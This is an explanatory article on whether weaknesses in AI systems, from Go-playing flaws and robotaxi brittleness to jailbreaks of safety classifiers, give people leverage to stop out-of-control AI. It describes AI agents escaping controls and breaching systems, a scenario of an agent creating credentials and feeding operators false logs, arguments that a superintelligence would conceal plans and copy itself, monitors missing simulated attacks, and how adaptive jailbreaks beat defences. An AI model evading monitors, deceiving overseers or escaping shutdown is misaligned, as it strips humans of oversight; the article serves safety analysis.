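# Exploitable weaknesses of AI systems as sources of human leverage and control

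## What it means to have leverage over an AI system

Human leverage over an AI system is the ability to change what the system does, or to stop it, by using one of its weaknesses or threatening to. These weaknesses vary widely. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes a strategy that human experts can learn and use to beat it consistently. The strategy exploits a mistake in how KataGo plays and leaves the machine running. A cruder weakness is that data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, need electricity, and someone can cut the supply. A power cut works regardless of how any program plays, but it also stops everything else in the building.

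People who worry about AI systems acting against human wishes disagree about whether weaknesses of either sort would help, partly because they use a few basic words loosely.

### Models, agents and loss of control

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and hardly at all from rules written by a programmer. *Training* sets these numbers by running the model on a huge quantity of examples or practice games and adjusting the weights a little each time, in whichever direction improves the result. *Running* a model means using the finished weights to compute an output from an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do that, and some developers publish their models' weights online.

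Running an AI model takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on electrical shutdown, argues that this makes a model harder to switch off, because the sites that could run it are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

A chatbot answers and then waits, but an *agent*, which is a model connected to tools, can act over many steps. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what agents can do with little or no human oversight. An agent can therefore collect things such as passwords, accounts and rented servers, which a chatbot could not use. Its operators may have to find and revoke all of them to be sure they have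 stopped it.

Colgan and colleagues, following the American policy research institute RAND, define *loss of control* as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A *rogue AI* is a system acting outside its operators' control. Journalists sometimes use the term more broadly. For example, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) also includes systems that pursue goals humans did not intend, which a system could do even if its operators could still shut it down.

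Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds, and the choice matters for leverage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a much more demanding definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Under that definition, a system that somebody could easily stop through a weakness was never out of control, which partly decides in advance whether people can have leverage over an out-of-control system. The RAND wording is more useful here because it leaves open whether people can regain control.

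The term "loss of control" covers a wide range of events. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, points out that a chatbot that slips past a guardrail technically counts, and so does a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown while it gathers resources around the globe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates *active* loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from a *passive* kind, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same. Exploitable weaknesses matter mostly for the active kind, because in the passive kind people may still be able to shut the system down but depend on it too much to do so.

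### Weakness, leverage and control

A *weakness* is a property of an AI system, or of something it depends on, through which someone can make the system fail or stop. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced system would depend on to function at global scale: data centres, networks, power, production facilities and autonomous robots. Each is a possible point of attack. Someone has *leverage* when they are in a position to use a weakness and using it would have an effect worth having. *Control* requires more than leverage. People have it when they can reliably direct, correct or shut down a system and remain in charge of what happens afterwards.

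A weakness in an AI system gives no leverage to people who cannot deliver the input that exploits it. If a model is being trained on a network with no connection to the outside world, many inputs might fool it, but no outsider can send them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, suggested such isolation as an extreme way to protect a still-vulnerable system from hostile outsiders. Similarly, if an agent escaped to hardware that nobody had located, its former operators might know exactly which input would derail it but have no way to deliver that input.

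Data centres draw on the public grid, so cutting that connection exploits a real weakness, but a system with backup power can keep running at least until the backup runs out. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A shutdown that does work can also be temporary. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system under containment may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, so relaxing the containment without first removing the threat would recreate the original problem.

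People can also stop a system without gaining control of the work it was doing. The Conscious Entities post *the kill switch* (2016) describes a colleague of the blogger who used to say that computers would never be dangerous, because one could always pull the plug. But if the computer is running air traffic control, pulling the plug means somebody has to land all the planes with pencil and paper. The post suggests remedies, including backup systems, simpler substitutes and tools that people can take over and operate by hand. People must prepare all of these beforehand, and a weakness in the computer does not provide them.

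### Five premises

The claim that weaknesses give people a durable advantage over AI systems breaks down into five premises:

1. **Existence:** Advanced AI systems have exploitable weaknesses.
2. **Access:** People can find one and trigger it in time.
3. **Effect:** Triggering it stops or constrains the system.
4. **Durability:** The weakness outlasts repair, including repair by the system itself.
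5. **Net benefit:** People gain more from the weakness than they lose through side effects and through others using it.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold for the same weakness, or for the same combination of weaknesses. This is easy to miss because each premise can look plausible when paired with the example that suits it best. Adversarial inputs (inputs chosen to make a system fail) make Existence look plausible, and power cuts do the same for Effect. But an input that makes a program lose at Go does not switch anything off, and a data centre's need for electricity does not mean that anyone can cut it off in time. Even someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones held, would end up with only about one chance in three for the conclusion.

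The existence of exploitable weaknesses has the firmest support, at least for the systems that people have tested. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives as its best guess that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit every contemporary machine-learning system that solves a non-trivial task. It is less clear whether this holds for far more capable systems. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) proposed that even a superintelligent system could stably have a flaw that makes it choose obviously badly in rare situations while it performs well everywhere else. He argues from puzzles in decision theory, the study of rational choice, so his argument bears more on what is possible than on what is likely. He says that evidence that builders could rarely or never produce systems of that ability with such flaws would refute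 his proposal.

The same body of work is less encouraging about Durability. FAR.AI's 2023 post gave subjective odds on when researchers would solve *adversarial robustness*, the problem of keeping a system working under inputs chosen to break it. The post counted the problem as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It put 20 per cent on a solution before transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did), 45 per cent on a solution afterwards, and 35 per cent on no solution ever. This implies an 80 per cent chance that the first transformative systems will be exploitable and a 65 per cent chance that the flaws will eventually be fixed. These numbers are guesses, and the reasoning behind the 45 per cent figure matters more than its size. Once much of the economy ran on vulnerable AI, there would be a lot of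 money for repairs, and advanced AI systems could do part of the research.

Even the "never" case supports Durability less than it seems to. FAR.AI's writers would be surprised if attacks from the 2020s worked on the systems of 2040, but they found it plausible that new attacks would keep appearing. A steady supply of new flaws could replace one lasting flaw, but people would have to gain Access again each time and find the next flaw before they needed it.

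The net benefit premise can fail even when the other four hold. A drastic shutdown could have enormous side effects. Gruetzemacher mentions supply-chain catastrophe from the loss of digital infrastructure and the failure of life-support equipment from the loss of power. Exploitable weaknesses could also do harm without a shutdown, because AI systems that do what people want have them too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the possibility that such systems, because others can exploit them, will be unable to hold in check misaligned AI systems (those with goals their makers did not intend).

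People who find the argument reassuring tend to have an off switch in mind. Axios reported that President Trump said we "always have something to stop them" and imagined a little gear for dealing with a robot someone does not like. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, takes the opposite view. It argues that a superintelligent adversary would know its own vulnerabilities and ours better than we do, and would plan accordingly. The two views do not strictly contradict each other, because Trump was talking about a misbehaving robot and the website about a machine that outthinks everyone.

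### Three targets

What the premises are worth depends on the system that people are trying to stop, and three targets need separate answers.

The first is *today's deployed agent*, which runs on known servers under accounts that its developer or a customer pays for. Stopping it takes a lot of work. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* works through an example in which an OpenAI engineer discovers that GPT-4 is preparing to copy itself across the internet. The company would have to turn off ChatGPT and several interfaces that other firms' software uses to reach the model, across multiple data centres. One company can still do all of this, provided it notices the problem and is willing to lose the revenue.

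OpenAI overhauled its procedures after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says, in hindsight, that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This procedure is a *designed control*, a means of stopping a system that its makers build in and intend to maintain. Where it works, people don't need to find a weakness in the system to stop it. But it only works if the monitor catches the danger. In tests at Anthropic, another AI developer, monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

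The second target is *an escaped agent of moderate ability*. Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It keeps creating new credentials for itself, so no complete inventory of its access exists. It extracts payments that look like consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Under the terms of the licence, the developer cannot shut down the adapted agent or the hardware.

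Physical weaknesses start to matter here because the software controls have failed but the agent still runs in a building that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues state that the scenario assumes the agent cannot quickly set itself up somewhere else. If it could move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, they think pulling the plug would probably not work. They also don't treat the failure of several safeguards at once as bad luck, because a capable agent could cause the failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. Access therefore depends partly on the agent's own behaviour.

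The third target is *a system more capable than people at nearly everything*. The evidence here consists of argument and extrapolation from narrower systems. Those who doubt that people would have leverage over such a system mostly argue that people would lack Access. *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to wait and conceal its plans until it was too late to respond. By the time its operators noticed, it might already be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

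Gruetzemacher offers the main reply, arguing that people do not need to outsmart such a system if they build their infrastructure around physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. His examples include hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous system can operate, and rapid physical shutdown of energy supplies under human control. He adds that credible measures of this kind might deter a hostile system by making the outcome of a takeover harder for it to predict. People would then have leverage through the threat of these measures, without having to use them. But the threat would also give the system a motive to disable the measures first, and it would be effective only if the measures were in place before the system was capable enough to interfere with them.

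KataGo is some evidence that a system can far exceed human ability and still have a weakness that people can exploit. But Wang and colleagues searched for that weakness using a copy of the program that stayed fixed and that they could query at will. Opponents of a system of the third kind might have neither advantage.

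## Brittleness in unfamiliar conditions

Brittleness is the tendency of an AI system to fail when conditions differ from those in its training, without anyone trying to cause the failure. A driverless car is brittle if it handles dry streets well but drives into floodwater. Brittleness takes the least effort to find of the weaknesses that might give people leverage, because ordinary use regularly exposes it.

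Brittleness differs from vulnerability to adversarial inputs in that nobody is trying to make the system fail. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* mentions a little graffiti on a road sign that fools a driverless car, and a suitably coloured pair of spectacles that defeats facial recognition. Somebody went looking for those inputs, so they are adversarial. The distinction depends on where the input came from, not on what is wrong inside the system. If mud splashed on the sign had the same effect as the graffiti, the flaw would be the same, but the failure would count as brittleness.

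To show that a system is brittle, someone has to test it both in conditions like those of its training and outside them, and find that it does well only in the first. A system that lacks an ability fails in both. A weak chess program, for example, loses even in familiar positions, so its losses don't show brittleness.

An ordinary software bug is a mistake in written instructions, which a programmer can find and correct. A brittle model may contain no faulty line, because its weights do what training rewarded. Its makers can train it on more examples or write a rule to catch the known problem, but neither step makes it much easier to predict how the model will behave in the next unfamiliar situation. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two kinds of fault apart in commercial products. A robotaxi combines trained models with written rules and human helpers, and a "software issue" in a recall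 notice could be in any part of the software.

### How training produces brittleness

Training reinforces any cue that reduces a model's errors on the training examples, whether or not the cue works elsewhere. Suppose every person in a detector's training footage is walking upright. A rule that responds to human bodies and a rule that responds to upright shapes with swinging legs then give the same answer on every frame, so they are equally accurate in training. The model may learn either rule or a mixture of the two, and the difference shows only when someone moves in another way, such as by crawling.

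A model can come to rely on a cue that is not perfectly reliable. Suppose a cue gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question in 98 of 100 training cases. A model that relies on it will score very well. In a setting where the cue is right in only 50 of 100 cases, the same model, with the same weights, will do no better than a coin toss. Testing the model on examples held back from the original data would not have revealed the problem, because the cue works on those too. More data helps when it includes cases where the cue gives the wrong answer, but someone has to think of those cases or encounter them.

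### Somersaults and a cardboard box

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre tells a much-repeated story about a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed to detect people. A team of Marines spent six days helping to train it. In Business Insider's retelling, they then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and another walked along grinning behind fir branches. The likely explanation, given in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, is that the developers had trained the system to detect humans walking.

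The story comes from a single witness, whom Scharre calls Phil. Several outlets have repeated it, but they all draw on the same book, so the repetition doesn't make it more credible. The story is poor evidence of how often such failures happen, though it is good evidence that they can.

WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) presents the episode as an example of what Scharre calls the brittleness of AI. Under the stricter definition used here, the disguises were adversarial inputs, because the Marines chose them to fool the detector. But the Marines needed no technical knowledge to guess what the training had left out, and a child rolling down a slope might have unintentionally escaped detection for the same reason.

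*Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) reports that the Marines worked out their tricks in a day. It is unclear what DARPA changed afterwards, so the case does not show how long the tricks would have kept working. Training the system on footage of people under boxes would presumably have stopped the box trick. The Marines could then have tried something else, since being detected in a game did them no harm, but someone approaching a hostile machine might get only one attempt.

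### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could disable a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on it (Curry, 2023, *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them*). The group, Safe Street Rebel, did this to cars from Waymo and General Motors' Cruise, the two companies then running driverless taxis in the city, shortly before the state regulator was due to decide whether they could expand.

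This too was deliberate, and brittleness is only part of the explanation. Stopping may well be the right response when an unexpected object appears on a car. A human driver would also stop, then get out and remove the cone, which an empty car cannot do. The designers had evidently not given the car a good way to recover on its own.

The trick stopped cars slowly, one at a time. Mission Local followed the activists one night and saw them stop one Waymo and one Cruise within 45 minutes. In the group's experience, company crews could arrive to free a car in as little as ten minutes. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the protests had little impact on its fleet. The company had an interest in saying so, but the numbers from that night fit the claim.

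Electrek (2023) was still reporting on the practice on 29 August, more than seven weeks after Curry's story, so the weakness seems to have stayed usable for most of the summer. The companies' visible response was to send people to the cars, and Waymo called the protests "vandalism", as KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported. It is unclear whether either company also changed its software. The cones stopped one car at a time, for minutes. Cruise's whole fleet came off the road only when regulators revoked its permit, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian later in 2023.

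### The San Francisco power cut

Nobody was trying to stop the cars on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stalled at intersections across the city with their hazard lights on. City officials, citing the company's own data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. (Some accounts turn this into 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stop several times.)

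Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The delays came mostly from a safety check in which a car occasionally requests human confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check out of caution in its early days, and it had worked during smaller outages. With so many signals dark at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people were on hand at any time to help the company's entire global fleet, and that mobile service also failed, so cars lost contact with their base.

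The brittleness therefore lay in the combination of cars, network and human helpers as much as in the trained driving software. Each car needed help only occasionally, which is manageable as long as the cars need it at different times, but the power cut made them need it at once. A fleet that runs the same software is exposed to this sort of failure in a way that human drivers, whose habits vary, are not. The stalled cars also blocked one another. According to a legal analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

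The acute failure lasted a few hours. Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m., and its chief executive told the mayor at 8:24 p.m. that all the reported locations were clear, according to texts described in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Service resumed the next day. Within three days of the outage, Waymo announced an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts. A Waymo manager told city supervisors in March that the company can now alert the fleet to an outage, so the cars don't need to ask for help at dark traffic lights. He presented this as a repair, and it probably is one, though only another large outage would fully test it. The change also removes a human check that the company had added for safety.

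### Repairs that did not hold

Waymo's record in 2026 suggests that a brittle spot can persist after a company tries to repair it. In May, Waymo stopped offering freeway rides because its cars had been driving into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that it returned to freeways in July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars had entered an active closure near Burlingame, despite the corrective actions that followed the spring incidents.

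A similar pattern occurred with flooding. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Later that month, its cars got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo told reporters that the storm had developed so fast that streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. It described these advisories as one input among several, but AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) shows that the cars still had trouble when the warning came late. One passenger's car got stuck three times, and a remote agent had to reverse it out twice. An advisory usually accompanies a flood, just as an upright walk usually accompanies a person, but a repair that relies on such a cue has the same kind of gap as the original fault. Weather services don't issue advisories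 for burst water mains, and Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to one.

In November heavy rain reached San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there too. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that cars were blocking intersections, apparently because they could not or would not drive through the water. The updates may have made the cars more cautious, so that they stopped in the road instead of driving into floods. That is safer for the passenger but worse for the traffic behind.

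Growth is part of the explanation. Waymo now operates in 15 American cities and is still expanding, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links this expansion to a steady stream of situations that the cars aren't prepared to handle. If a fleet halves its failure rate per trip but makes four times as many trips, it will have twice as many failures. The rising number of incidents is therefore compatible with the cars getting better at driving.

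### Whether brittleness fades with general ability

Robotaxis are specialised systems, and a more general one might cope better with unfamiliar conditions. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures something close to this ability. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 per cent, according to the foundation's later rescoring.

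Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on games from the test's semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that presents the game to a model and passes back its moves. Astra got that score with the Standard harness, which lets every company's model carry forward only the notes it selects. With a second harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. It also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain ahead of machines in that sort of efficiency.

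Some of the earlier weakness came from the test conditions. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it scored only 7.8 per cent on the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of this apparent brittleness to the harness. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six once its reasoning carried over. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding, though ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 98.6 per cent on the other at its highest reasoning setting, and 17.5 and 98.0 per cent at its "low" setting.

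This is mostly bad news for anyone counting on brittleness. Even on the like-for-like measure, leading models went from almost total failure to solving most of the test in half a year. Astra also adapted partly during play, and ARC Prize describes how it turned unfamiliar mechanics into compact rules and a private shorthand for tracking the game. A detector with fixed weights will keep missing the same cardboard box until its makers retrain it, but a system that learns during the task may fail only once or twice before the trick stops working, without anyone repairing it.

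ARC Prize acknowledges that the result has limits. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended, and the foundation does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. Flooded streets and half-closed freeways are closer to the conditions in which someone might need a rogue system to fail, and puzzle scores do not measure how a strong general model would behave there. The safer reading is that brittleness shrinks quickly wherever developers can measure it, though it may not disappear as ability grows, and that people cannot assume today's gaps will exist in next year's systems.

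### Why exposed flaws get repaired, and whom accidents harm

AI systems now in use are clearly brittle in unfamiliar conditions. A self-driving car company with years of experience and a strong commercial reason to avoid embarrassment still had cars ending up in construction zones in late 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 scores somewhat weaken the case that much more capable systems will also be brittle.

Durability is a bigger problem, because of how people discover brittle failures. When ordinary use exposes a flaw, the developer learns about it along with everyone else. The developer then has reason to fix it, because the flaw costs money and regulators may require a fix, as California's did. Frequent failures get noticed first, so the flaws that last longest tend to be rare ones, which people usually can't plan to use because they haven't seen them. People can search for flaws deliberately, as Wang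 and colleagues did with KataGo, but the result is then an adversarial input rather than plain brittleness.

The failures in construction zones and floods show that a general type of failure can persist through several repairs. That somewhat supports Durability but gives people little leverage, because someone who knew in August 2026 that Waymo's cars still had trouble with roadworks could not have predicted which closure they would enter, or whether they would stop or drive on. One passenger in the May incidents told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone, with police in the distance. A system in unfamiliar conditions fails in whatever way its training happens to produce, which may mean speeding up instead of stopping.

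Accidental failures also harm people who do not oppose the system. During the power cut, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. The conditions least like an AI system's training are often emergencies for people as well, so the system fails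 when people are least able to cope with the failure.

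## Whether defences catch up with attacks on language models

Developers of language models have spent years trying to prevent *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon. This makes language models a good test of Durability. If jailbreaks keep working despite this effort, flaws in more capable systems might last too. If defences stop them, someone who hopes to use such a flaw in an emergency may find it already fixed.

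Research on jailbreaks usually treats the attacker as a criminal or terrorist and the developer as the defender. Someone who wants leverage over a rogue AI is in the attacker's position, so better defences against misuse tend to reduce that leverage.

### How the defences work

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples of such requests paired with the desired responses. This leaves gaps, because people can phrase a request in far more ways than any set of examples covers. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares this training to retrofitting security into a computer system whose designers had not planned for it.

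*Adversarial training* tries to fix a model's weaknesses by adding attacks to its training examples. The developer collects or generates inputs that fool the model, trains it to respond properly to them, and then looks for inputs that fool the improved model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that image-recognition models trained on a fixed set of attacks soon failed against new ones. Only training that kept searching for new attacks made models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

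Another approach leaves the main model alone and adds a *classifier*, a second model that checks either the user's request (an input classifier) or the main model's answer (an output classifier). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. The developers write a list of content to allow and content to block, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, along with translated, reworded and disguised versions. It also invents new jailbreak attempts, so the classifiers get a form of adversarial training too.

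The output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each word or part of a word, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

Any of these defences can look strong if testers try only attacks that existed when it was built. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Security researchers usually insist on this harder test, because a defence that works only while attackers don't know about it may not work for long.

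### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

"The Attacker Moves Second" did not need a fundamentally new kind of attack. Its automated methods propose an input, observe how the defended model responds, and use the result to choose the next input. The study also included an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants between them succeeded in all.

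Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model against jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test. Another trained defence, MetaSecAlign, is meant to protect agents against instructions hidden in the material they read. Attacks from a standard fixed collection beat it 2 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks beat it 96 per cent of the time. Of four stand-alone detectors, three let through more than 90 per cent of attacks and the fourth let through 71 per cent. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

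The conditions favoured the attackers, who assumed plenty of computing power and could see a detector's confidence score after each attempt. They tested whether anyone could beat each defence, but did not measure how much effort that took. Most of the 12 defences were research proposals rather than systems that a large company monitors and repairs every week. The results are strong evidence that a defence's success against old attacks means little, but weaker evidence about what it takes to beat a well-funded defence in daily use.

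### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's classifiers are a better guide to well-funded defences, because the company has published results for several versions. To test the prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, and offered up to $15,000 for success. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that works across a range of forbidden requests, in this case ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement reports that 183 people took part.

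After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. An improved version refused more than 95 per cent of a set of jailbreak attempts not seen in training, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

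In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get past a version with eight levels. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. By then, nobody had found a single jailbreak that worked on every level.

Anthropic's researchers kept testing the original design and found that attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement classifier that reads the question and the answer together. This takes more computation, so the researchers added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the classifier. In the production version, the first check is a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already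 computes as it writes, and it passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic.

Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk finding if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them, and as universal if it got them for all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
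| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The rate of high-risk findings fell from about one in 53,000 attempts for the original version to one in 198,000 for the production version, but the second figure is based on a single finding. At the original's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The differences between the three later versions are too small to mean much.

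A result of zero universal jailbreaks means only that a particular group of testers found none in the time they had, which was about 1,736 hours for the production version. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The drop in refusals and extra computing is less ambiguous. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the production version would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. It needs about 3.5 per cent of the extra computing the original design needed. A company is much more likely to keep a defence running if customers barely notice it.

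### What a working jailbreak costs

In 2026, an automated attack defeated two of the strongest classifier systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that finding universal jailbreaks cost about $330 for Anthropic's classifiers and about $210 for the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. On biological questions not used to develop the attack, answers from Anthropic's model contained on average about a quarter of the technical details graders looked for, or 68 per cent with some extra prompting. The figure for GPT-5 was about 76 per cent.

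The attack was harder than those prices suggest. The researchers spent months developing it, and somebody at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. The attack took 660,000 queries in one case and 800,000 in the other, from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Ordinary accounts would probably have been banned after so many blocked requests. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that better classifiers alone may not stop this kind of attack, and it recommends that companies watch for suspicious patterns across many requests.

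Time is another measure of how hard a system is to attack. Over two years, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and an attack that was already public to get biological-weapons answers from one of them, but more than seven hours and a new attack to get them from the other.

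Progress has been uneven, though, and developers have concentrated on the requests that worry them most. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's Xander Davies (2025) says that breaking a model's safeguards takes five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, and that models with published weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The same unevenness appears between companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI project, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. They built the attacks by combining known techniques, 1,000 at random and another 500 with expert guidance. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and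 385 of the expert ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

None of them worked against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with the random method would cost about $58 for Grok and more than $14,000 for either of the two strongest models, if the method can find one for them at all.

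GPT-5.6 withstood 1,500 ready-made attacks in this test, but Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. The $14,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a determined expert would have to spend. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document released with the model, gives some idea. According to Penligent, a security firm, the card reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to the launch. Some took only hours, although the testers had extensive inside access that ordinary users lack.

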